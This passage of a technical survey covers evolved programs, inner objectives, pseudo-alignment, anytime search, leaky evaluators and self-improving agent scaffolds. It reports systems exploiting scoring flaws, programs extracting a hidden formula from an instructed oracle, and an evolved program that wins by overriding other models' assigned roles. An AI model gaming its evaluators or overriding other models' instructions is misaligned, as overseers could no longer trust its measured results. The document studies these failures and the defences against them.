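A network's behavior comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which has a name or a comment. Researchers therefore work from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. They often train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

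In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network can choose a move in one pass, without any tree search around it. In positions where the network identified a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy. Interfering with the activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. The study shows that the network looks ahead in such positions, but not that it runs a general search over many lines, and it identifies no function by which the network compares them.

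In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network with no built-in planning. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. The researchers probed the network's activations for the direction in which the agent would later move or push a box at each square, and they saw plans form and change before the agent acted. When they wrote a different plan into the activations, the agent tended to follow it. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra computing steps before moving, and this benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the plans.

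*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) may come closest to finding an objective in this kind of network. It partly explains the mechanism of a similar Sokoban player, in which groups of activations extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The strength of an activation works somewhat like a value, because it helps determine which branch of a plan the network keeps. But these values are spread over several layers, and the network handles each box separately, so no single number plays the role of `radius`.

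Large language models show traces of planning too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated candidate rhyme words before it began the second line. When they suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line that ended in another. This is evidence of a goal for one line of verse, but it reveals little about what the model pursues more broadly.

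These studies show that some networks contain plans on the tasks chosen for study. Failing to find a plan in another network is weak evidence that it has none, since the probe may have looked for the wrong thing. With an evolved program, a reader can at least go through all the code.

### Does a readable objective make a program safer?

Novikov and colleagues used an evolved formula, rather than a neural network, to rank machines for Google's data center scheduler. They chose the formula partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do.

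*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), a study in algebraic geometry, shows how people can catch a bad measure and how they can miss one. It concerns singularities, which are points where a geometric shape is not smooth, such as the point where a curve crosses itself. A blow-up replaces such a point with the set of directions through it, which can separate the crossing branches. For complicated shapes one blow-up is not enough, and mathematicians want to prove that repeating the process eventually removes every singularity.

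The standard proof uses a ranking function, which measures how bad the singularity is. If the rank falls with every blow-up and cannot fall forever, the process must end. Such functions exist for ordinary numbers, but in the number systems Bérczi studied, where for example 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, the known ranking functions sometimes rise. He therefore accepted a function that could stay level or rise for a while, as long as it fell within a bounded number of steps.

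AlphaEvolve wrote the ranking functions, and a fixed simulator carried out the blow-ups and counted violations. The functions did not search, but they measured progress, as an inner objective does. In the first few runs, some of them exploited signals in the simulator's state that changed with time, such as the number of surfaces that earlier blow-ups had created. A function that returns 1,000 minus that number falls whenever a blow-up creates a new surface, however bad the singularity is, so it would pass the test without proving anything.

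Bérczi responded by giving the functions only a fixed list of measurements of the current singularity, with no access to the history of the run. He also required identical inputs to produce identical outputs. This requirement would not have been enough by itself, because a function that receives a step counter as an input and subtracts it from 1,000 would meet it. In addition to the safeguard of readable code, Bérczi plotted the ranks over time and logged every violation and plateau, which helped him recognize perfect scores that came from weak tests.

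A later function compared singularities by five numbers in order, using each one only to break ties in those before it, and had no violations on 71 test cases. Bérczi drew a general conjecture from it and then found counterexamples. He extended the tests to 100 harder cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function with no violations on any of them. The earlier function was no harder to read than the new one. Reading it showed what it computed, but not whether that quantity would always fall, which was an open mathematical question.

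Interpretation is even harder in search mode, where Georgiev and colleagues describe the programs as not easy to interpret. Each line of code may be clear, but when a chain of programs produces the final object, each program's objective explains only its own part of the search.

An explicit objective is therefore safer in the limited sense that people can inspect it, change it and test it separately from the search, but they still have to know what it should be.

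### Pseudo-alignment in two functions

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general. They call it robustly aligned if the agreement also holds on new data. They had neural networks in mind, but pseudo-alignment is easy to reproduce in code.

Suppose an evolved program plans delivery routes. It tries thousands of routes and returns the one with the lowest `cost`. The evaluator scores that route by `travel_time`, where lower is better.

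```
def cost(route):                # in the evolved program
    return sum(road.length for road in route)

def travel_time(route):         # in the evaluator
    return sum(road.length / road.speed for road in route)
```

If every road in the test maps has a speed of 50 km/h, the travel time is always the length divided by 50. Ranking routes by length then gives the same order as ranking them by travel time, and the program gets a perfect score. Adding a thousand more test maps with the same road speed would make no difference.

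Suppose the program is later given a map with two routes to a customer. One is 10 km long at 50 km/h and takes 12 minutes. The other is 12 km long at 80 km/h and takes 9 minutes. The program picks the first, and more search time cannot correct the choice, because the first route scores better on the objective in its code.

Selection does not prevent this, because a program that minimized the true travel time would score no higher on the test maps. Under a tight time limit it might score slightly lower, since it does an extra division for each road and so tries fewer routes.

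A reader can see that `cost` never uses the speed, but whether that is a mistake depends on the maps the program will be used on, which the code doesn't specify. A developer who suspects a problem can check without running the search, by making maps with varied speeds, computing both functions for the same random routes, and looking for pairs of routes that the two functions rank differently. If the program were a neural network, the developer would first have to find the cost function inside it.

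The same check on the matrix program would find disagreements everywhere, because the program's loss was never meant to equal the evaluator's score. Those disagreements do little harm, since anyone can test a finished method against the 4,096 equations before using it. The delivery program's answer goes to the driver without any such test.

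## What changes with more time or different inputs

An evaluator runs a program on a chosen set of inputs with a certain amount of time and computation, called the evaluation budget. The deployment budget, which is the time and computation the program gets in use, may be larger or smaller, and the inputs may be quite different. With extra time, a program that prints five stored coordinates still gives the same output, while a program that searches may return a better answer, the same answer, or an answer that only looks better.

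### Quality as a function of time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can stop and return an answer at any moment, and that gives better answers the longer it runs. The annealing loop for five circles is an anytime algorithm if it returns `best` whenever someone interrupts it.

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) describes anytime algorithms by their performance profiles. The simplest profile is a function Q(t), the expected quality of the answer after time t. To estimate it, an engineer can run the program many times on typical inputs and record the quality of the best answer at regular intervals. The curve usually climbs steeply at first and then levels off.

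An evaluator with a fixed time limit measures only one point on this curve. Suppose that two programs have the profiles

Q_A(t) = 1 − exp(−0.01t) and Q_B(t) = 0.7(1 − exp(−0.5t)),

where t is in seconds and 1 is the best possible quality. Program A might be a slow annealing search, and program B a greedy method with a quick round of repairs.

| Time | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.10 | 0.70 |
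| 60 seconds | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 120 seconds | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 seconds | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With a limit of 10 seconds, selection favors B, and A will probably leave no descendants. If the developers later allow 1,000 seconds, B's quality stays at 0.70, and A, which could have used the extra time, has probably been lost. Selecting at 1,000 seconds is just as harmful if users have to stop the program after 10, because it favors A, which reaches only 0.10 by then.

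Developers have a reason to keep the time limit for each evaluation short, because they can then test more programs with the same processor time. Cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 10 lets the outer search test a hundred times as many.

Chacón Sartori and Blum (2025), in *irace-evo*, took the time limit into account when they evolved part of an algorithm for packing items into bins of several sizes and prices at the lowest total cost. In each round, the algorithm quickly builds rough packings, pools their bins, and has an exact solver pick the cheapest combination from the pool. A language model rewrote only the rule that chooses a bin for each item in the rough packings. The original rule just divides a bin's cost by its load. They warn that a better rule could still give worse results under a tight time limit, presumably because a slower rule leaves time for fewer rounds. To avoid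 a mismatch, they used 150 seconds of processor time both during evolution and in the final tests, so their results do not show which rule would do better with an hour.

### Cooling schedules and time limits

A search may be unable to use extra time because its settings were chosen for a particular run length. Suppose the circle-packing loop starts at a temperature of 0.01 and multiplies it by 0.9999 after every move. After 100,000 moves, the temperature is about 0.00000045, and the probability of accepting a move that shrinks the radius by even 0.00001 is about one in four billion. If the user allows a million moves, the other 900,000 can only refine the arrangement the search has already reached.

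With a factor of 0.99999, the temperature would take a million moves to fall that far, and the search would have ten times as long to escape poor arrangements. This slower schedule suits only long runs, because after 100,000 moves the temperature is still about 0.0037, and the loop accepts a drop in radius of 0.005 about 26 percent of the time.

The outer search can tune a cooling schedule to a particular run length without being told to. In the triangle program of Pelleriti and colleagues, the edit that lengthened the annealing runs to 280,000 steps also raised the cooling factor from 0.99992 to 0.99993 and lowered the starting temperature from 0.15 to 0.12. These changes nearly cancel out, so the final temperature is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ before the edit and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ after it. A user who changed only the number of steps would also change the final temperature.

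Zilberstein calls a procedure that must be given its running time in advance a contract algorithm, and one that can be stopped at any time an interruptible algorithm. An annealing program with a known time limit can set its temperature by the fraction of the time used, so the schedule fits any limit. Without a known limit, it can run for 1 second, then start again with schedules of 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, keeping the best answer from all the runs. A user who interrupts it just before the end of the 8-second run has waited almost 15 seconds and gets an answer at least as good as the 4-second run's. The total wait is always less than four times the length of the longest finished run.

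Other searches can use extra time without any such adjustment. In the hexagon program of Kravatskiy and colleagues, every round begins with large disturbances, so the program keeps exploring in additional rounds. This may help explain why it set records when given more computing time.

### Scoring the whole run

An evaluator can also reward good answers throughout a run, instead of only at its end. Van Stein and Bäck (2025), in *LLaMEA*, use a language model to evolve complete optimization algorithms, which they test on standard mathematical functions with known minimum values. The error of an answer is its distance above the minimum. Let yᵢ be the base-10 logarithm of the smallest error after i evaluations of the function, with values above 2 counted as 2 and values below −8 counted as −8. For a run of N evaluations, the score is

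(1/N) × the sum over i from 1 to N of (1 − (yᵢ + 8)/10).

An algorithm whose error stays at 100 or more scores 0, one that reaches 10⁻⁸ almost at once scores nearly 1, and one whose error is 10⁻³ for the whole run scores 0.5. If two algorithms reach the same final error, the one that reaches it sooner scores higher.

A later version, LLaMEA-HPO, keeps this measure for the same kind of test function but has a separate program tune the numerical settings. According to Chacón Sartori and Blum, this reduces calls to the language model by up to a factor of 20.

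Averaging quality over the run suits a user who may stop the program at any time, but it can pick the wrong program for a user who always waits until the end. After 200 seconds, program A has reached a quality of 0.86 and program B is still at 0.70, but A's average over those 200 seconds is 0.57 and B's is 0.69. A's answers are better from 120 seconds onward, but its average does not overtake B's until about 314 seconds. The measure also counts function evaluations instead of seconds, so slow code between evaluations does not affect it.

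### Inputs outside the scored set

A performance profile is an average over some set of inputs, and different inputs can change the whole curve. The starting graphs may be one reason the Ramsey programs of Nagda and colleagues did not seem to carry over to other Ramsey numbers, even with more time. The program for R(4, 13) starts from a graph in which each vertex has 42 neighbors. This graph must contain triangles, because otherwise the 42 neighbors of any vertex would form an independent set, far larger than the 12 vertices allowed. Triangles are allowed for R(4, 13) but not for R(3, 13) or R(3, 18). Even with more time, a program for either of those numbers that started from this graph would still have to undo much of its structure before it could make progress.

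Georgiev and colleagues ran an experiment in which the scored inputs covered only part of the intended range. They used Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the goal is to place as few non-overlapping rectangular tiles as possible on an n by n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple arrangement takes 2n − 2 tiles, and the true minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For n = 36, these are 70 and 45.

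The prompt specified a method that works for every n, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for all perfect squares, sometimes with a program that happened to work without using the principle behind the solution. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one of these programs on every grid size, it was optimal for some of the other sizes and suboptimal for the rest. The best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that is best for all n, and selection did not favor the general one.

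A related problem appeared when Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a rule that arranges n thin triangles to overlap as much as possible, so that they cover little area. They suggested a known arrangement that works when n is a power of two. AlphaEvolve extended it to every n, but the quality changed abruptly near the powers of two. With one triangle more than a power of two, the program placed the extra triangle far from the others. The researchers saw these jumps when they plotted the results for all n, and they reduced them with a further prompt.

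Results can also fail to carry over to larger inputs. Another problem is to find a set of N numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products. In arithmetic modulo a prime, with N close to the square root of the prime, the known constructions give about N^1.5 sums or products. For primes near a billion, where N is about 30,000, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better. After analyzing the method, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from the small size of N and would become negligible for very large primes.

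Showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n reportedly helped its programs generalize better, as did scoring each program on a family of related problems.

The bin-packing experiment shows how much results can vary even when the time limit stays the same. Chacón Sartori and Blum ran their system ten times, producing ten new placement rules, and compared each with the original rule on three price lists. A bin of size 250 costs 2.5 times as much as one of size 100 with linear prices, about 1.6 times as much with concave prices, and about 4 times as much with convex prices. The table shows how often one of the two strongest rules beat the original.

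| Items | Linear prices | Concave prices | Convex prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 35% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 35% | 14% | 91% |

A low percentage of wins can reflect ties as well as losses. On small problems with convex prices, the old and new rules performed about equally, probably because 150 seconds was enough for either to find a very good packing. Making the problem larger has much the same effect as shortening the time limit, so differences between the rules become visible. These differences don't always favor the new rules, and another of the ten never beat the original on the largest problems with convex prices.

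Tests on new inputs also need a strong program for comparison. *Capability-Bounded Code Evolution with Large Language Models* (Cozzuto, 2026) evolved programs that plan delivery routes for vehicles of limited capacity, then tested them on problems not used during evolution. The programs always returned valid routes and beat some weak methods. They did worse than the Clarke–Wright method from the 1960s, which starts with a separate route for each customer and repeatedly merges the two routes whose combination saves the most distance. PyVRP, a modern routing program, beat both, so the evolved programs offered little practical advantage.

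### Public and private contest scores

Programming contests come with held-out tests. The outer search scores programs on public inputs, while AtCoder's final ranking uses private ones. For 30 pairings of a run and a contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues took each program that had set a new best public score and scored it again on the private inputs. Two of the four systems overfit to the public tests, at the expense of the private ones, on at least 30 percent of the problems for which they had results.

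The problems on which performance dropped varied by system. On problem ahc024, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests. ShinkaEvolve's programs lost 1,610 points there, although their public score had risen.

These changes are very large, given that human contestants average about 1,260 points. Slightly worse answers alone seem unlikely to lower a score this much, so the programs may also have failed on some of the private inputs. The figures are good evidence that gains on the public inputs can be misleading, but they come from too few runs to be strong evidence about which system generalizes better.

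### Why longer searches find more scoring errors

An anytime algorithm keeps the best answer it has found, so more time never makes its answer worse by its own measure. If that measure contains errors, the answer's true quality can fall while its measured quality rises.

Suppose a program picks the delivery route with the shortest estimated travel time. Every available route really takes 60 minutes, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the program compares 100 routes, the lowest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true time, or 52.5 minutes. If it searches longer and compares a million, the lowest estimate will on average be about 4.9 standard deviations below, or about 45 minutes, but the chosen route will be no faster.

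If the routes' true times do differ, part of the winner's apparent lead is real. When true times and errors are both normally distributed and have the same variance, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical route is error. A longer search still finds faster routes, but it also overstates their speed by more.

Many scoring errors are large or systematic. For example, a simulator might have a bug that gives an enormous score to one plan in every hundred million. A program that tries a million random plans in 10 seconds has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a plan. In 1,000 seconds it tries a hundred million, and the chance rises to about 63 percent. A 10-second test would therefore probably miss the bug, but a program that runs for 1,000 seconds in actual use would probably exploit it. A search guided by the score can find such a plan sooner if similar plans also score slightly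 too high.

### Leaky verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues repeatedly found that AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in their evaluators. They call an evaluator leaky if it gives good scores to invalid solutions. A common cause is checking a condition at a limited number of points when it must hold everywhere. For example, the polynomial 1 − zᴷ is zero at K evenly spaced points on the unit circle, but its absolute value is 2 halfway between them. An evaluator that checks only those K points would score the polynomial as if it were zero everywhere.

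The first problem in their project had a leak of this kind. AlphaEvolve proposed mathematical functions, and the evaluator estimated their integrals numerically and also scored thousands of simple transformations of each function, an early form of the idea behind search mode. AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the integration method. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions of bounded height with steps of fixed width.

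In another problem, they could identify the exploit exactly. The task was to find the fewest triangles a large graph can contain if it has a given fraction ρ of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, each giving a point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator connected the points with straight lines and measured the area below them, with a smaller area earning a better score.

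Mathematicians knew the exact minimum triangle density for each ρ, and AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the smallest possible one. The true curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line joining two of them passes below it. For example, the minimum is 0 at ρ = 1/2 and 2/9 at ρ = 2/3. Halfway between these points, the line is at 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points where the lines cut off as much area as possible.

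The solution was a new evaluator that connected the points without ever falling below the true curve. The minimum triangle density never decreases as ρ grows, and it rises by at most 3 times the increase in ρ. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. In the example, this gives 0.222 halfway between the two points, which safely overestimates the minimum. With the new score, AlphaEvolve's points converged to the correct curve.

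These cases show that program evolution exploits scoring errors in practice. They do not measure how exploitation grows with running time, or how much of it comes from the outer search and how much from any search inside the programs.

### Exact checks, held-out scores and realistic budgets

The strongest safeguard is a check that cannot accept a wrong answer. For one problem about functions, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator using ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower one using exact fractions. The fast one could let wrong answers through, and the slower one was more reliable. For a problem about points and lines, where rounding can hide whether a line passes exactly through a point, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the test exact but ruled out some arrangements.

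An exact check can also come after the search. For spheres that touch a central sphere, the score is the sum of all the overlaps, and rounding usually keeps it above zero. Georgiev and colleagues accepted totals small enough to prove mathematically that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby.

Rigorous calculation can lower the reported result. A search for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes found a shape with an estimated volume of 1.84, but the rigorous calculation guarantees only 1.81. That is still more than the 1.77 estimated for the better of the two earlier candidates.

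Travel times and contest scores have no exact check of this kind. The usual alternative is to score the selected program on held-out inputs, which removes the advantage it gained from lucky errors on the original ones. This works only if the held-out scores are not also used to choose a program. If a developer compares 100 equally good programs on the held-out inputs and reports the best score, luck inflates that score too.

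Testing on new inputs also does not fix a flawed measure, since the same faulty integration method would produce wrong scores for new functions too. A second evaluator that works differently can reveal such a flaw. For the overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed areas with a geometry library and confirmed them by sampling many points. When they evolved polynomials using a limited number of points on the unit circle, they checked the results afterward on a finer set.

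Developers should also run the final tests at the deployment budget, to choose the right program and to find errors that appear only in a long search. Testing only the winners of a short evaluation would miss program A. Letting some of the losing programs run a little longer takes little compute and guards against this. Between 10 and 20 seconds, A improves from 0.10 to 0.18, while B gains only about 0.005. Plotting a program's score against its running time can also help show whether it searches at all. If nobody knows in advance how long a program will run in use, a hard time limit at least prevents it from searching for longer than anyone has tested.

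## Evolved programs that call language models

Every runtime search described so far chooses among options that its code defines. The circle-packing loop can only move one point slightly, and the delivery program can only return a route on its map. An evolved program can also send text to a language model while it runs and act on the reply. Researchers call code that decides when and how to call a language model, and what to do with its replies, a scaffold or a harness. A very simple one looks like this:

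```
best = model("Solve this task: " + task)
repeat 10 times:
    draft = model("Improve this answer: " + best)
    if score(draft) > score(best):
        best = draft
return best
```

This is local search again, but a language model proposes each new candidate instead of choosing from a fixed list of moves. The model may change one word, return a completely different answer, or write code for the scaffold to run. The same few lines of code can therefore be used to search for a proof, a packing or a bug fix.

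However, the source code alone no longer determines the program's behavior. Given the random seed, a reader can work out exactly what the annealing loop will do. To predict what the scaffold will do, the reader also has to know which model it calls, because the same code may work well with one model and badly with another. If `score` calls a model to grade the draft, even the inner objective is partly written in English, which the model may interpret in unexpected ways.

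### The function-guessing game

Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve write programs of this kind in two experiments, which they call somewhat artificial. In the first, each program had to identify hidden functions of one variable. It earned 1,000 currency units for every function it guessed to within a small error, and it could buy three kinds of help:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| The value of the function at one point | 1 |
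| An answer to a simple question from an oracle, a language model that knows the function | 10 |
| An answer to any question from a second language model that does not know the function, with the option to run any code in the reply | 10 |

The functions ranged from linear to complicated combinations of special functions. The game ended after five wrong guesses, so a program did best to guess only when it had good evidence.

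The early programs queried the oracle about properties of the function, such as whether it was periodic or a polynomial. They then sent the answers and the function's values at ten points to the second model, with a prompt to write a custom search function that would find the exact formula. They ran the returned code and submitted its result. With five oracle queries, this procedure would use 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 units, a small part of the reward.

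The last step is a runtime search. The evolved program contains only a request for this search, and the second model writes new search code for each hidden function.

To avoid rewarding programs that could guess only one type of function, Georgiev and colleagues tested each program on about a hundred functions. This took hundreds of model calls per program, so they could afford only very cheap models. The oracle had instructions never to reveal the function, but some phrasings of a question led it to state the formula in its answer, for example when explaining whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. Evolution selected programs that exploited this leak, and the best programs were those that extracted the formula fastest.

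Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes", so each answer carried at most one bit, too little to contain a formula. After this change, the evolved programs beat programs that could only request function values. Georgiev and colleagues give no figures, and they found the result less reliable than they had hoped. The cheap oracle often answered hard questions wrongly, and the second model did not always return good search code.

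### Three guards and a cheap model

The second experiment was a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player does not know which guard is which and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door.

A random choice of door earns $70 on average, but a nested question guarantees $110: "If I were to ask you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" If it is, the truthful guard says yes. The liar would say no if asked directly, so the honest answer to the nested question is no, and the liar says yes. The third guard tells the truth about Door A and also says yes. If the question is about Door B instead, the third guard lies twice, and the two lies cancel. So one question about Door A and, if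 necessary, one about Door B are enough to find the $110.

Three cheap language models played the guards, and the evaluator averaged a program's earnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve began with a strategy worse than random and found the perfect one within minutes. That strategy earned only $83 on average, because the models often misread the nested question.

According to notes generated by AlphaEvolve's language model, the bottleneck was the guards' misreading of the question, not the logic. Evolution then produced two clearer phrasings of the same question, which earned $93 and $94. Later versions replaced the logic with attempts to override the guard models' assigned roles, and the last of them earned the full $110.

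The final program is a worse solution to the puzzle as written than the correct strategy, because it asks a direct question, which a liar who kept to the rules would answer falsely. It scores higher only because of how these models respond to its wording. With a different model, the same two programs could rank the other way around.

### Scaffolds that write scaffolds

Georgiev and colleagues treated model calls as an extra tool for the evolved program. Other systems aim to improve the scaffold itself through evolution.

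Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a solution to some task, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can take its own source as the solution to improve. If I₀ is the first improver, L the language model and û the measure of an improver's quality, each round computes

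Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The measure û is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of ordinary tasks. Only the improver's code changes from round to round, while the language model, the tasks and the measure stay fixed.

Testing an improver requires running it, so the number of model calls grows with the number of improvers and tasks. If each run can call the model up to 20 times, testing 10 improvers on five tasks each can take up to 1,000 calls. Zelikman and colleagues therefore limit the number of calls.

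GPT-4 rediscovered many basic search methods, writing improvers that used beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, with the language model proposing the changes. One improver kept its three best solutions, tracked whether bold or cautious proposals succeeded more often, and stopped after three rounds without progress.

The main test task was to predict whether a hidden subset of ten bits contains an odd number of ones, using examples, some of them mislabeled. Over the rounds of self-improvement, average accuracy on new instances rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver evolved with GPT-4 on this task also beat the original improver on five tasks not used to evolve it. Scores rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on the logic problem 3-SAT, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on an assignment problem.

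*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), or ADAS, uses a fixed scaffold, the meta-agent, to design separate programs. The meta-agent reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, and writes it as a single function that calls a language model to answer questions. It reviews each design twice for novelty and can repair a failing one up to five times. It then adds the design and its score to the archive.

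El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested how much the archive contributes. They ran the loop on four sets of questions (mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge and graduate-level science) and changed only the information given to the meta-agent. The table gives the average test score of the design that did best in training.

| Designs shown to the meta-agent | Average test score |
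|---|---|
| None: best of the seven human-written starting designs | 49.0 |
| All designs so far, as in ADAS | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse when shown every earlier design than when shown none. Showing it the best designs gave no clear advantage on new questions over independent attempts. Gideoni and colleagues found much the same for mathematical programs. Each condition had three runs, so small differences could be chance.

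El and colleagues also compared the costs of designed and human-written agents. A designed agent costs C₀ + n·C₁ for n questions, where C₀ is the cost of the design process and C₁ is the cost per question. On two of the four sets, the designed agent became cheaper per correct answer than the human-written one after about 15,000 questions. On the other two it never did, because the improvement was too small to offset the cost of the design process and the higher running costs.

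### Agents that edit their own code

STOP measured an improver by its results on other tasks, but a program that does well on those tasks may still be poor at improving itself. One way to narrow this gap is to use tasks that resemble self-improvement. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this by evolving coding agents, which are scaffolds that let a language model read, write and run code. Editing such an agent is also a coding task, so each agent can work on its own source code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it uses a benchmark score instead of a proof.

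The starting agent had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, a separate model reads the log of a task the agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent then implements the proposal in its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system draws parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

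1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves 20 percent and has no children still has a weight of 0.047, so weak agents remain in play.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents acquired more precise editing tools and a form of runtime search, in which later versions made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best one. The language models, the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

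Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered. On SWE-bench, the score reached only 39.0 percent when the starting agent made all the edits, 39.7 percent when the best agent was always the parent, and 23.0 percent when the system kept only the latest working agent. These comparisons are not at equal cost, because the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the first and third variants cost about $10,000 each.

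*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents share what they learned. The system picks two parents that score well and solve different tasks from other agents. Each parent then edits its own code using both parents' earlier changes and logs of a task that each one failed. The best agent solved 71.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7 percent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 percent. A run of either system cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

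Most of the helpful edits improved tools and workflow, such as a tool for extracting code snippets and better handling of tests. Sharing spread these improvements. Of nine important tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs, the best agent had eight with sharing and five without it.

The rise in SWE-bench score from 20.0 percent at the start to 71.0 percent overstates what evolution achieved, because Weng and colleagues switched both systems from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. Comparing the two systems with each other is fairer, since both followed the same schedule.

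Later systems change parts of the design that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants) instead of the agent's own score alone. The survey also describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task. An evaluator that reads such a program before the run does not see the code that will finish the task.

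### Gains after a change of model

The three-guards puzzle suggests that evolution can fit a scaffold to the weaknesses of one model. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by running their starting and evolved agents on other models.

| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in evolution) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
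| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in evolution) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gain carried over on SWE-bench and grew with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it almost disappeared on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot gain of about one percentage point is weak support. The Polyglot agent may mostly have compensated for problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

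Testing the agents on a different benchmark gave a more encouraging result. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. That second agent scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, only a little above the starting agent.

Weng and colleagues found that their best agent beat the starting agent with every GPT and Claude model they tried, on both benchmarks. They attribute this to evolution having changed the tools and workflow instead of tuning prompts to one model. Even gains that transfer across models may shrink over time. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, though they expect harder tasks to keep some components useful.

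### Evolving the outer search

A language model can also rewrite the code that an outer search uses to pick parents and write prompts. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) evolve this code, which they call the search strategy, alongside the solutions. A strategy selects one or more earlier programs to modify, may add others as examples, and tells the language model whether to refine the program, redesign it, or change it freely.

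EvoX begins with random selection. It runs each strategy for a window of W evaluations, and if the best score has barely improved by the end, a language model writes a new strategy based on the record of earlier ones and the current state of the population. The system grades each strategy by

J = (s₁ − s₀) × log(1 + s₀) / √W,

where s₀ and s₁ are the best scores before and after the window. An improvement from 8.0 to 8.1 counts twice as much as one from 2.0 to 2.1, because log 9 is twice log 3. Improvements are usually harder to find when the score is already high. The solutions collected so far stay in place when the strategy changes, and people fix the evaluator, the formula for J and the rule for when to replace a strategy.

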